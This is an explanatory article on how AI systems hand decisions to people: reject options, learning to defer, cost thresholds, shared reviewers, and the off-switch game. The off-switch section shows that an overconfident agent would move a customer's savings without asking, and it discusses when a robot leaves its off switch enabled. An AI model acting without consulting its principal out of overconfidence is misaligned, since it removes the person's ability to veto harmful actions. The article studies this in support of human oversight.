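# Deferral and escalation: how AI systems hand decisions to people

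## What a handoff is and the forms it takes

In a handoff, an AI system passes a decision to a person. Designers build handoffs into automated systems because a model that answers every case also answers the ones it is likely to get wrong, and a wrong answer in medicine, engineering or lending can do serious harm. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey the field and expect a model that can hand off cases to be more accurate on those it keeps, earn more trust from users and still save time, since people handle only a few cases. Those gains depend on how the system picks the cases to hand off, which is a machine learning problem, and on what people do with them, which is largely a problem for psychology.

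A bank might use a predictive model to process loan applications. The model uses income, debts and credit history to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay. It approves an applicant with a 97% probability and refuses one with a 4% probability, and no employee looks at either file. A third applicant has a 62% probability. Approval is the better guess, but it would be wrong for 38 out of 100 such applicants. The bank has set a threshold of 80%, and the system hands over any case where the model's estimated probability of being correct is lower than that, so a loan officer decides this one. This handoff is called a deferral. The officer is the reviewer, and the files she receives form the deferred set. The rejector is the part of the model that determines, for each file, whether the model or the officer decides.

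Instead of a single 80% threshold, a lending system can use two cut-offs. It refuses applicants whose estimated chance of repayment is below 20%, approves those above 80%, and sends the rest to the officer. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study this double-threshold design for uses such as fraud detection and medical triage. The right cut-offs depend on how the burden of a review compares with the harm of a mistake.

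Real lending systems sometimes use similar words to mean high risk, whereas a deferral indicates doubt about the answer. The automated underwriting system of the US mortgage company Fannie Mae returns "Refer with Caution" for some files. According to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* (2019), that result indicates a greater risk of serious delinquency than an approval does. High risk does not imply doubt, because a model can be quite sure that an applicant will not repay.

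### Four arrangements

The bank could divide the work between model and officer in several ways, which differ mainly in who makes the final decision. Under deferral, the model decides the applications it keeps, without anyone checking the answer before it takes effect, and the officer decides the deferred ones. Large online platforms moderate content this way. An algorithm filters out material that is easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*).

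The bank might instead give the whole file to an agent, a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps. The agent requests payslips, compares them with the application, finds that the employer's name does not match, and asks the officer whether to go on. This is an escalation, in which the agent passes a decision up partway through a task instead of acting on its own answer. The officer decides only what the agent escalates, which leaves many steps to the agent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, point out that each tool call, reply or committed change contains an implicit choice not to escalate. In their experiments, a language model first predicted the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose either to implement its prediction or to escalate. The same model gave the answer and chose whether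 anyone would review it, with no separate rejector.

A more cautious bank lets the model recommend approval or refusal on every application and has the officer decide every one. Strictly, this involves no handoff, because the decision is always hers. The important factor is her reliance on the AI, meaning how far her decisions follow its recommendations. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Professionals do both. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed less accurately when they were given wrong advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists tended to ignore correct AI advice,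 especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. One measure of reliance is advice acceptance, the share of cases in which a person changes an initial choice to the one the AI recommends.

An AI adviser can also abstain, which means giving no advice on a case that the user decides either way. The officer again makes the final decision on every application, and the model controls only whether she gets a recommendation. Wolczynski and colleagues distinguish the abstention policy, the rule for when the system withholds advice, from the abstention regime, which is what users hear about that rule and then experience over repeated cases. If two banks used the same policy but only one explained it to its officers, the two groups of officers might interpret a missing recommendation quite differently.

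Published work uses these words loosely. Bondi and colleagues call the whole literature selective prediction, and Wolczynski and colleagues class methods that defer to human judgement as abstention methods. A study's label is therefore a poor guide to the arrangement it tested, and it is safer to check who decided the cases.

Most AI agents now used in British finance seem to be advisory. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 196 firms in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that most agents in use recommend actions while people remain responsible for the decision and its execution, and that only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses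 and describe the firms that took part, not the sector as a whole. Some British financial firms also use something close to deferral. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that in the 2024 edition of the survey, 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of these used models that decide a range of matters alone but need human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones.

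Applying a finding from one arrangement to another requires an argument. For example, Wolczynski and colleagues expect abstention to reduce the workload of users who consider themselves experts, because they have fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own judgement. Under deferral, a withheld recommendation increases the reviewer's workload, because she receives a case she would otherwise never have seen.

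The cases differ as well. An officer who receives advice on everything sees easy and hard applications mixed, while a reviewer sees mostly those that are hard for the model, so her accuracy on all applications may poorly predict her accuracy on these. An officer can also overrule the AI's bad advice, but nobody catches its wrong decisions on the files it keeps. Advice acceptance can't be measured where the AI recommends nothing. The definition of "correct" can differ too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count a loan prediction as correct if it matches the lender's recorded decision, whereas a bank wants to know whether the borrower repays. Results from one arrangement can still apply to another if someone shows that the people in both see similar cases, with similar information and the same power to decide.

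### When the model and the officer do better together

Suppose 100 applications reach the bank, 60 clear and 40 doubtful, and someone can tell the right decision on each. The bank employs two officers, A and B, and wants to calculate how much deferring to either one would improve on using the model alone.

| | 60 clear applications | 40 doubtful applications | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 95% | 60% | 81% on average |
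| Model right | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Officer A right | 54 | 32 | 86 |
| Model on clear, officer A on doubtful | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| Officer B right | 57 | 29 | 86 |
| Model on clear, officer B on doubtful | 57 | 29 | 86 |

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. This model is calibrated because it is right on 57 of the 60 applications where its stated confidence is 95%, and on 24 of the 40 where it is 60%. If its stated confidence were 95% on those 40 doubtful applications as well, none would fall below the bank's threshold of 80%, and the model would keep all 100 and get 19 wrong. But calibration is not enough for a good handoff. A model whose stated confidence was 81% on every application would also be calibrated, but it would never defer, because its confidence would not separate the clear applications from the doubtful ones.

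Coverage is the share of cases that the AI decides without a person, here 60%. Engineers often fix the coverage first and derive the threshold from it. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues explain in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) that at a target coverage of 90%, roughly 10% of cases should go to people. Joint accuracy is the accuracy of the AI's and the reviewers' decisions taken together. With officer A, it is 57 plus 32, or 89%, which is higher than both the model's 81% and her own 86%.

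Officer B is as accurate as officer A overall. But suppose she is right wherever the model is right and also catches 5 of its 19 mistakes, all of them among the doubtful files. The mixed system then scores 86%, the same as officer B alone. A better rejector could not raise the score, because she is never wrong on an application that the model gets right. The bank would still spare her 60 files without losing accuracy, which may be reason enough to defer.

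A system that combines a model and a person can outperform both only if each gets some cases right that the other gets wrong. If one party makes errors only on cases that the other also gets wrong, the better party working alone does as well as any combination. Even when each party could correct some of the other's errors, a gain isn't guaranteed, because the rejector, which decides which cases go to the person, has to find those cases without knowing the answers.

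Bondi and colleagues give figures of this kind for the task of telling whether an animal is present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of the images and the AI on 97.2%. A perfect allocation, which always picks whichever of the two is right, would reach 99.4%. These figures imply that both failed on about 0.6% of the images, the AI alone on 2.2% and the volunteer alone on 3.3%, so they mostly made errors on different images. The 99.4% is an upper limit because a perfect allocation requires knowing in advance who will be right.

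### From the reject option to learning to defer

Early work on this problem did not include a reviewer. A classifier with a reject option can return no answer, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by C.-K. Chow on character recognition. Many accounts begin with his later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A system that rejects more cases makes fewer errors on the rest, and Chow described the rule that gives the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. Under this rule, the system rejects a case when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule out for two classes. With a rejection cost of 0.2 and an error cost of 1, the system answers yes above a probability of 0.8, answers no below 0.2 and rejects in between,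 just as the bank does. Only the side of the cut-off matters, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

A model may err for different reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term ambiguity rejection for cases where the model cannot recover the true relation between the features and the outcome. For example, two loan applicants may have identical files but only one repays, and the bank could not work out which one from more files of the same sort. Novelty rejection covers cases too unlike the training data, such as an applicant with a form of income that no earlier borrower had. A confidence threshold is a weaker guard against novelty because the model's confidence estimates may be unreliable in such cases.

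Selective prediction, which El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised in 2010, pairs a function that makes predictions with one that decides whether to release them. Mozannar and Sontag explain that it limits how often the system may reject a case, whereas the older approach assigned a penalty to each rejection. Selective prediction assumes that no expert handles the rejected cases. They are left out of the accuracy figure, although in a bank, for example, someone still has to decide them.

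Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, also took that decision into account and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. The same is true at the bank. An officer who got only 20 of the 40 doubtful applications right would lower joint accuracy to 77%, so the bank would do better to leave every file to the model. Madras and colleagues therefore trained the model on the errors of the whole system, including the person's. They also proved that the older approach is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

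Their experiments used records of criminal defendants and of patients, with simulated decision-makers who had information that the model lacked. In one scenario, they flipped the decision-maker's answers with 30% probability on one subgroup, either the younger defendants or the male patients. This made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. On the defendants' records, the best deferring systems still beat both the model and the decision-maker. They handed over more cases from the subgroup on which the decision-maker was reliable and fewer from the other. This supports the point about complementary errors, but every decision-maker was a trained classifier rather than a person.

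Most of the early work assumed that the AI system doesn't affect how people answer. Madras and colleagues describe the decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box". In Mozannar and Sontag's model, the expert's answer depends only on the case at hand, not on which other cases the system hands over. Muric and Minton go further and assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes. When researchers did use human answers, they often took them from people who had worked without knowing of any AI, as Bondi and colleagues note of several earlier studies.

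The assumption is that a reviewer's accuracy on an application does not depend on which other applications reach her or on what information the system gives her. A bank can then calculate joint accuracy from old files without running the system. The 89% in the table is calculated this way. It is correct only if officer A, who got 32 of the 40 doubtful files right when they were mixed with easy ones, also gets 32 right when they arrive as a group with a notice that the model made no decision. If she got only 29 right, the bank would do no better than with her alone, and the early work had no experiments to rule that out.

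## Choosing which cases go to a person

The loan example took the bank's 80% threshold as given. A bank can work out its own threshold from the cost of a review, the cost of an error and how often the reviewer is right.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a review costs the bank £20 of an officer's time, a wrong decision costs £400, and the officer is always right. If the model's answer on a file has probability p of being correct, letting the model decide costs £400 × (1 − p) on average. At 97% that is £12, so the model should decide. At 90% it is £40, so the file should go to the officer. The threshold is 95%, where both options cost £20.

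With c_l for the cost of a review and c_w for the cost of an error, a handoff is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w. Rearranged, the system should hand over a case when

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, for a calibrated model, this threshold gives a lower expected cost than any other. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a review costs more than half as much as an error, the bank should never pay for one, because the more likely of two possible answers always has at least a 50% chance of being correct.

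The formula assumes that all errors cost the same, which is often false. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) studies applications for bank accounts, where accepting a fraudster does far more damage than turning away an honest applicant. In the paper's central scenario, a wrongful rejection costs 0.057 times as much as an accepted fraud. If an accepted fraud costs £400, a wrongful rejection costs £22.80. Suppose a review costs £20 and is always correct. The system should then accept an application when the chance of fraud is below 5%, because the expected loss is less than £20. By the same reasoning, it should reject an application when the chance of fraud is above about 12%. An analyst should review everything in between, even though each of those applicants is at least 88% likely to be honest.

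### Reviewers who make mistakes

If the officer is right only with probability h, a handoff costs the review plus her own expected errors, c_l + (1 − h) × c_w. The system should then hand over a case when

p < h − c_l/c_w

An officer who is right 90% of the time makes errors that cost £40 per file on average, so handing her a file costs £60 in total. The model's errors also cost £60 per file on average when it is right 85% of the time, so the threshold falls from 95% to 85%.

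The bank should use Officer A's accuracy on each kind of application, not her overall average. In the earlier table, she was right on 32 of the 40 doubtful applications, or 80%, so the threshold for those is 75%. The model's confidence on them was 60%, so they should go to her. She was right on 90% of the clear applications, which puts the threshold for those at 85%. The model should decide these itself, because its confidence on them was 95%. The costs for all 100 applications are as follows.

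| Who decides | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 19 | £7,600 | £0 | £7,600 |
| Officer A alone | 14 | £5,600 | £2,000 | £7,600 |
| Model on clear, officer A on doubtful | 11 | £4,400 | £800 | £5,200 |
| Model on clear, officer B on doubtful | 14 | £5,600 | £800 | £6,400 |

Joint accuracy was no higher than Officer B's accuracy alone, but deferring to her still saves £1,200 compared with using the model alone. The threshold for the weaker officer who was right on only 20 of the doubtful files would be 45%, below the model's 60%.

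When reviews cost nothing, the rule simplifies to giving each case to whoever is more likely to be right. Alves and colleagues start from this form. All these versions treat h as fixed for a given reviewer and case, but the handoff itself can change how well the reviewer judges.

### What a biased confidence estimate costs

The system never observes p, so it compares the threshold with an estimate, which may be biased. If the stated confidence is always 5 points too high, a file with a true probability of 92% shows up as 97% and stays with the model. The expected cost is £32, when a faultless review would have cost £20. The model keeps every file with a true probability between 90% and 95%, so the bank's effective threshold is 90%. If the estimate is always 3 points too low, the effective threshold is 98%, and the officer spends £20 on files where the model's errors would have cost as little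 as £8.

In general, a bias of μ moves the effective threshold to 1 − c_l/c_w − μ, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If files are spread evenly over the range just below the threshold, doubling an overconfidence of 5 points to 10 makes the total loss four times as large, because twice as many files are affected and the average waste on each rises from £10 to £20.

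Overconfidence can cost the bank more than underconfidence. An underconfident model wastes at most the £20 price of a review on any file, while an overconfident one may decide a file on which it is no better than a coin toss, at an expected cost of £200. A bank that is unsure which way its model errs therefore has some reason to set the threshold a little high, if its officers have the time and are accurate enough.

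A constant bias is easy to correct once the bank has measured it, because the bank can shift the threshold by the same amount. A bias that varies between groups is harder to correct. Suppose the model is 10 points overconfident about self-employed applicants and 10 points underconfident about salaried ones. With equal numbers of each, its average confidence matches its average accuracy, but the system keeps too many self-employed applicants' files and hands over too many salaried applicants' files. The bank therefore has to check calibration separately for each group that might differ.

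Mistakes about the other quantities cause the same harm. A bank that prices an error at £200 when it costs £400 will set the threshold at 90% instead of 95%. A bank that believes its officer is right 95% of the time, when she is right only 80%, will set the threshold at 90% instead of 75%. It will then send her files on which the model is 85% accurate, at an expected cost of £100 per decision instead of the £60 it would cost to let the model decide.

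### Fixed triggers

A bank can avoid relying on the model's confidence by using a fixed trigger, a rule that sends every case with some visible feature to a person. Two natural features to use are the size of a transaction and whether anyone can reverse it, both of which are stand-ins for c_w. The table shows how the threshold changes with the cost of an error when a review costs £20.

| Cost of an error | Threshold, reviewer always right | Threshold, reviewer right 90% of the time |
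|---|---|---|
| £40 | 50% | 40% (never hand over) |
| £400 | 95% | 85% |
| £4,000 | 99.5% | 89.5% |
| £40,000 | 99.95% | 89.95% |

If the reviewer never makes mistakes, high stakes push the confidence threshold for skipping review so close to 100% that no confidence estimate can be trusted to show a case meets it. A model that is right on 99% of payments still has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a run of 100, so 100 correct payments are not enough to distinguish it from a model that is right on 99.9%. Suppose the bank trusts confidence figures only up to 99%. A £20 review is then worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than £20/0.01, or £2,000. If a wrong payment means losing the whole sum, the bank should have a person check every payment above £2,000, whatever confidence the model reports.

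Irreversibility raises the required confidence in the same way. A payment to the wrong account might cost £40 to put right if the bank can recall it and £4,000 if it can't. A payment that can be recalled needs only 50% confidence to go through without review, and one that can't needs 99.5%, even though the model's confidence may be the same for both.

The right-hand column of the table shows that with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold never reaches 90%, however much money is involved. If the model is right 92% of the time on large transactions, sending them to her makes the outcome worse. A size trigger therefore only helps if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on large transactions. One remedy is to pay for a better review when the stakes justify it. Suppose that two officers working together cost £60 and are right 98% of the time. If an error costs £400, the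 total expected cost is £68 for the pair and £60 for the single officer. If an error costs £40,000, it is £860 for the pair and £4,020 for the single officer.

A fixed trigger also takes no account of how hard a case is. It sends a routine £5,000 payment to an officer even when the model has a 99.9% chance of being right, so the review costs £20 and prevents an expected loss of £5. It lets through a £1,000 payment when that chance is 95% and the expected loss is £50. The advantages of a trigger are that an auditor can verify that the system followed it and that an overconfident model cannot bypass it. A system can combine the two kinds of rule, using a trigger for cases where an error would be very costly and a confidence threshold for the rest.

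### When review time is capped

A threshold based on costs may send officers more files than they can read. Suppose the model's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. At a threshold of 95%, nine files in ten go to a person. If the officers can read only two in ten, they should get the files with confidence between 50% and 60%, where the model's error rate is highest. Officers who make no mistakes would correct 45 errors in every 100 files from that band. They would correct 35 per 100 in the next band, from 60% to 70%, and 5 per 100 in the last, from 90% to 100%.

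The cap also shows what more staff would be worth. Under the threshold rule, reviews would stop at 60% if each one cost £160, because an error at that point is 40% likely and costs £400. Reviewing the next file would cost the bank only £20 of an officer's time, so hiring is worthwhile until the expected saving from one more review falls to £20.

Muric and Minton show that, for any calibrated model and faultless reviewer, reviewing a case prevents an expected min(s, 1 − s) errors, where s is the model's estimated probability that the answer is yes. This is largest at s = 0.5, so under any review budget the best policy is to review the cases closest to 0.5. That holds only when the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible. If the aim is a high F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases found, the best single cut-off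 is half the highest F1 score the classifier can achieve. For example, a classifier whose best F1 is 0.6 should answer yes above 0.3, and the most useful cases to review are no longer centred on 0.5.

In their simulations, reviewing 20% of cases brought the F1 score to about 0.93 for a model with a balanced mix of confident yes and no answers, and further reviews helped less and less. They also applied the method to their own system for matching records that refer to the same person or thing, which appeared to reach an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of pairs reviewed. But they had no true labels for those pairs and calculated the score from the model's own probabilities, so the figure is reliable only if the model is calibrated.

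Bondi and colleagues used a capped rule that doesn't assume a calibrated model or a faultless reviewer. The rule hands over every image whose model score lies between two limits. They chose the limits using a set of wildcam images for which they had the model's score, a volunteer's answer and the true label, maximising joint accuracy while keeping the deferral rate at or below r. With only two limits to choose, a computer can try every pair on a grid, which has about 5,000 pairs at steps of 0.01. For each pair, the program replaces the model's answers between the limits with the volunteers' answers, counts the correct decisions, and discards the pair if the deferral rate exceeds r.

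The best interval of scores to defer need not be centred on 0.5. If volunteers are poor at spotting animals in images that score around 0.5, but better than the model around 0.3, the search can select an interval around 0.3. Deferring more images raised the system's expected accuracy, but the researchers chose to defer only 1%, which already improved on both the model and the volunteers alone. The method needs human answers to past cases across the whole range of scores, which many organisations don't have. It also counts all errors equally, although the same search could minimise total cost instead of maximising accuracy.

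### Doubt about what the person wants

So far the uncertainty has been about a fact, such as whether a borrower will repay. It may instead be about what the person an agent works for would prefer. For example, an agent might be able to move a customer's savings into an account that pays more interest but allows no withdrawals for a year. Even with the interest calculated exactly, the agent has no way to calculate how much she minds losing access to the money.

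*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this kind of doubt with a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot is designed to maximise value for the human, but it has only a probability distribution over how much the action is worth to her. Switching off is worth zero.

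Suppose moving the savings is worth 10 to the customer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first and she never misjudges her own interests, she accepts the move when it is worth 10 and vetoes it when it is worth −10, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than if the agent acts at once.

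Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational human about an action is never worse for a robot than its best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The human's answer is useful because it depends on the action's value. If lightning triggered the off switch instead, the shutdown would carry no information about that value, and the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch enabled.

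The advantage shrinks if the customer can be wrong. Let her judge correctly with probability h, whether the move is good or bad for her. She then accepts a good move with probability h and a bad one with probability 1 − h, and the expected value of asking is

0.6 × h × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − h) × 10 = 10h − 4

At h = 0.9 asking is worth 5. At h = 0.6 it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and below 0.6 it is better not to ask. This is the earlier threshold rule with a review cost of zero. The agent should hand over the decision when its own probability of being right, here 0.6, is lower than hers. Any review cost she bears is subtracted from the value of asking, so she has to be correspondingly more accurate for asking to be worthwhile.

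The two rules match because the possible gain and loss are the same size. When the possible loss is much larger, the agent needs more reliable approval before it acts. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, acting at once has an expected value of −34, so the best alternative to asking is to leave the savings where they are. Asking is worth 46h − 40, where h is the probability that she is right, so it beats doing nothing only if h is above 87%.

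A fixed h may be too pessimistic about large decisions. In the model of human error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. Under their formula, someone who judges correctly 60% of the time when the stakes are plus or minus 10 would be right about 98% of the time at plus or minus 100. However, they did not test this assumption about people. They also give a counterexample, in which a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The stakes are high, but the car's goal is clear and the toddler should not have an off switch.

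An agent that is certain of a move's value has no reason to ask about it. If the agent is sure that the move is worth 10, acting is worth 10 and asking is worth 10h, which is less if the customer ever errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a version in which the human first signals her preferences. When she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to ask about everything, which makes it too inefficient to be useful.

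Overconfidence about preferences therefore does the same harm as overconfidence about facts. If a customer judges correctly 80% of the time and the true probability is 0.6, asking is worth 4 and acting is worth 2. An agent that wrongly puts the probability at 0.9 will calculate 8 for acting and 7 for asking, so it will move her money without asking her.

### Reviewers shared among many cases and agents

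All the rules above apply to one case at a time, as if the reviewer were always available. But a 10% cap limits only the average, so an officer who can read 10 files a day may get 30 on Monday and none on Tuesday.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social media platforms. It cites figures from Facebook: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms typically use fixed thresholds on estimated harmfulness to decide which posts a person should see. When many borderline posts arrive together, the queue grows and harmful posts stay up while they wait. When few arrive, reviewers sit idle while the system makes mistakes on posts just outside the thresholds.

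Their alternative adjusts to the queue. For each type of post, the system estimates the total loss it would cause by deciding alone, over the time people will see the post. It compares a weighted version of this loss with the number of similar posts already waiting, which represents the delay that one more would impose on later arrivals. The system sends the post to a reviewer only if the weighted loss is greater. A bank could similarly raise the price of a review as the queue grows. If each waiting file adds £5 to the £20 price, a review costs £70 when 10 files are waiting, and the threshold for a faultless officer falls from 95% to 82.5%.

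Lykouris and Weng also show that borderline posts are not always the best ones to send to a reviewer. If every post of one type is slightly harmful, a review would change nothing. Review is more useful for a type that is harmless on average but includes some very harmful posts that only a person can pick out. Lykouris and Weng prove that their rule comes close to the best possible performance as posts stay visible for longer, but they assume that reviewers always see the true harm of a post.

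An agent that lacks information can also look for it before asking anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each agent is missing one requirement, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching while the question waits.

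Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, and that a search finds an answer that is there half the time. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If every earlier search has failed, the second has a 21% chance and the sixth about 2%. For an agent with no other work left, the best policy sets two thresholds on the number of failed searches, one for sending its question to a person and one for when to stop searching and wait once the question has been sent.

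The thresholds differ because the agent can avoid the penalty for interrupting the manager only before it asks. In one of their examples, the penalty is 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay, and 1 to the manager for answering, and she is available half the time. Once the question is pending, the agent should give up after five failed searches, whatever the interruption penalty was. The threshold for asking rises with that penalty. The agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

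An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer. Wang and colleagues give an example where adding one unit of other work raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%, and the policy is still optimal. Asking few questions is therefore poor evidence that an agent uses people's time well.

When several agents send questions to one manager, no score based only on an agent's own task can always rank the questions correctly. For example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the manager should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first and let A's agent search, because a successful search would free her for the third task. The proposed policy estimates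 how much each pair of tasks delays the other and adds up the estimates. In simulations with three or four tasks, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking.

They also tested the policy using language-model agents on purchasing tasks and a scripted human. When searches were expensive and the human was rarely available, the policy cost 11.2% less on average than one that ignored the competition for her time, though there were only ten sets of tasks and the savings varied widely among them. When searches were just as expensive but she was always available, it saved nothing. The model leaves out the risk of acting wrongly, which is central to the threshold rule, because its agents never act on a guess and every answer they get is correct.

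Organisations with several reviewers also have to decide who gets which case. Sending each case to the best available reviewer can use up that reviewer's time on cases others would handle almost as well. Suppose reviewers A and B each have time for one more case. On the first case, A would be right 95% of the time and B 90%. On the second, A would be right 90% of the time and B only 60%. If A takes the first case because she is better at it, B has to take the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping the cases raises it to 1.80.

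Alves and colleagues solve this problem for whole batches of fraud alerts. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each alert. A solver then finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost that keeps every analyst within their daily limit. With nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it beat a method that gives each alert to the highest-scoring analyst with time left. But the automatic classifier and the nine analysts each got about a tenth of the alerts in the experiments, so the results are more about who should review an alert than about whether a person should review it at all.

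The gain also depends on good estimates of each analyst's accuracy. In the scenarios where a wrongful rejection cost least, the estimates were worse than chance at telling the analysts' correct decisions from their incorrect ones, and in one of these scenarios the method did no better than assigning alerts at random. Alves and colleagues also warn that a system like theirs may send the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose record will then look worse than her colleagues'. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would make the comparison fair and provide new data for estimating each analyst's accuracy.

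## Training a classifier to defer

The rules so far require knowing the probability that the model is right on a case and the probability h that the reviewer is right. A bank starts out knowing neither, but it can train a classifier and a rejector on old files if each file records the applicant's details x, the true outcome y and the officer's own answer m. The files where m differs from y show which kinds of application the officer gets wrong.

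### The joint loss and the best rule

Let f(x) be the classifier's answer on a file, and let r(x) be 1 if the rejector hands the file over and 0 if the model keeps it. The quantity to minimise is

joint loss = average of (1 − r(x)) × 1{f(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × 1{m ≠ y}

where 1{...} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A file adds one error if whoever decided it was wrong. The earlier system that deferred to officer A made 11 errors on 100 applications, a joint loss of 0.11.

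The choice on one file has no effect on the others, so the best system takes the smaller chance of error each time. If the model answers, it should name the most probable class. Let h(x) be the probability that the officer is right on a file with these details. The best rule is then the earlier threshold rule with free reviews, and the system hands over a file when

h(x) ≥ the highest class probability at x

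The officer may know things that aren't in the file, for instance from meeting the applicant, so h(x) can be higher than the best class probability even if the model is as good as the file allows. The rejector has to recognise such files from x alone.

A computer can't learn this rule by minimising the joint loss directly. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A slight change usually alters no decisions, so the number of errors stays flat and then jumps when a file switches from right to wrong. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss designed to lead to the same decisions.

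### A surrogate with an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of classes. For loans, the network then produces three scores, for "repay", "default" and "defer". The softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. The system follows whichever option has the largest share. The loss on one training file is

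−ln(share of the true class) − 1{m = y} × ln(share of "defer")

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the share for the true class grows. The second term shrinks as the share for "defer" grows, but it applies only to files where the officer was right. On files where she was wrong, only the first term remains, so training raises the share for the true class. This lowers the share for "defer", because the shares add up to 1.

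Suppose the shares on one file are 0.3 for "repay", 0.2 for "default" and 0.5 for "defer", and the applicant did repay. If the officer predicted repayment, the loss is −ln 0.3 − ln 0.5 = 1.20 + 0.69 = 1.90. A gradient step raises the score for "repay", lowers the score for "default" and leaves the score for "defer" unchanged. If she predicted default, the loss is 1.20, and the step raises the score for "repay" and lowers the other two, "defer" more than "default". Over many files, "defer" gains a large share on the kinds of application she tends to get right.

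With unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, the shares settle at the class probabilities and h(x), each divided by 1 + h(x). If a doubtful file has a 60% chance of repayment and the officer is right 80% of the time, the shares for repayment, default and deferral are 0.6/1.8, 0.4/1.8 and 0.8/1.8, or 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44, so the system defers. If a clear file has a 95% chance of repayment and the officer is right 90% of the time, the shares are 0.50, 0.03 and 0.47, so the model decides. Both decisions follow the best rule, and Mozannar and Sontag prove that this always happens, a property known as consistency.

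Consistency is a guarantee only about the minimum over all possible functions, whereas a bank trains a particular type of model on a limited number of files. The guarantee also depends on the assumption, common in the early work, that the officer's answer on one file doesn't depend on which other files she receives.

### Estimating how often the reviewer is right

A bank that pays for reviews needs to know h(x), the probability that the officer is right, to set its threshold for deferring. In theory, it can calculate this from d, the share that the softmax function gives to "defer", since h(x) = d/(1 − d). A share of 0.44 gives about 80%. But the softmax function allows d to exceed one half, and a share of 0.6 would give an impossible probability of 150%.

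In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a system on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The system's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% on 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped such values at 100%, the estimates differed from the expert's actual accuracy by 7.58 percentage points on average.

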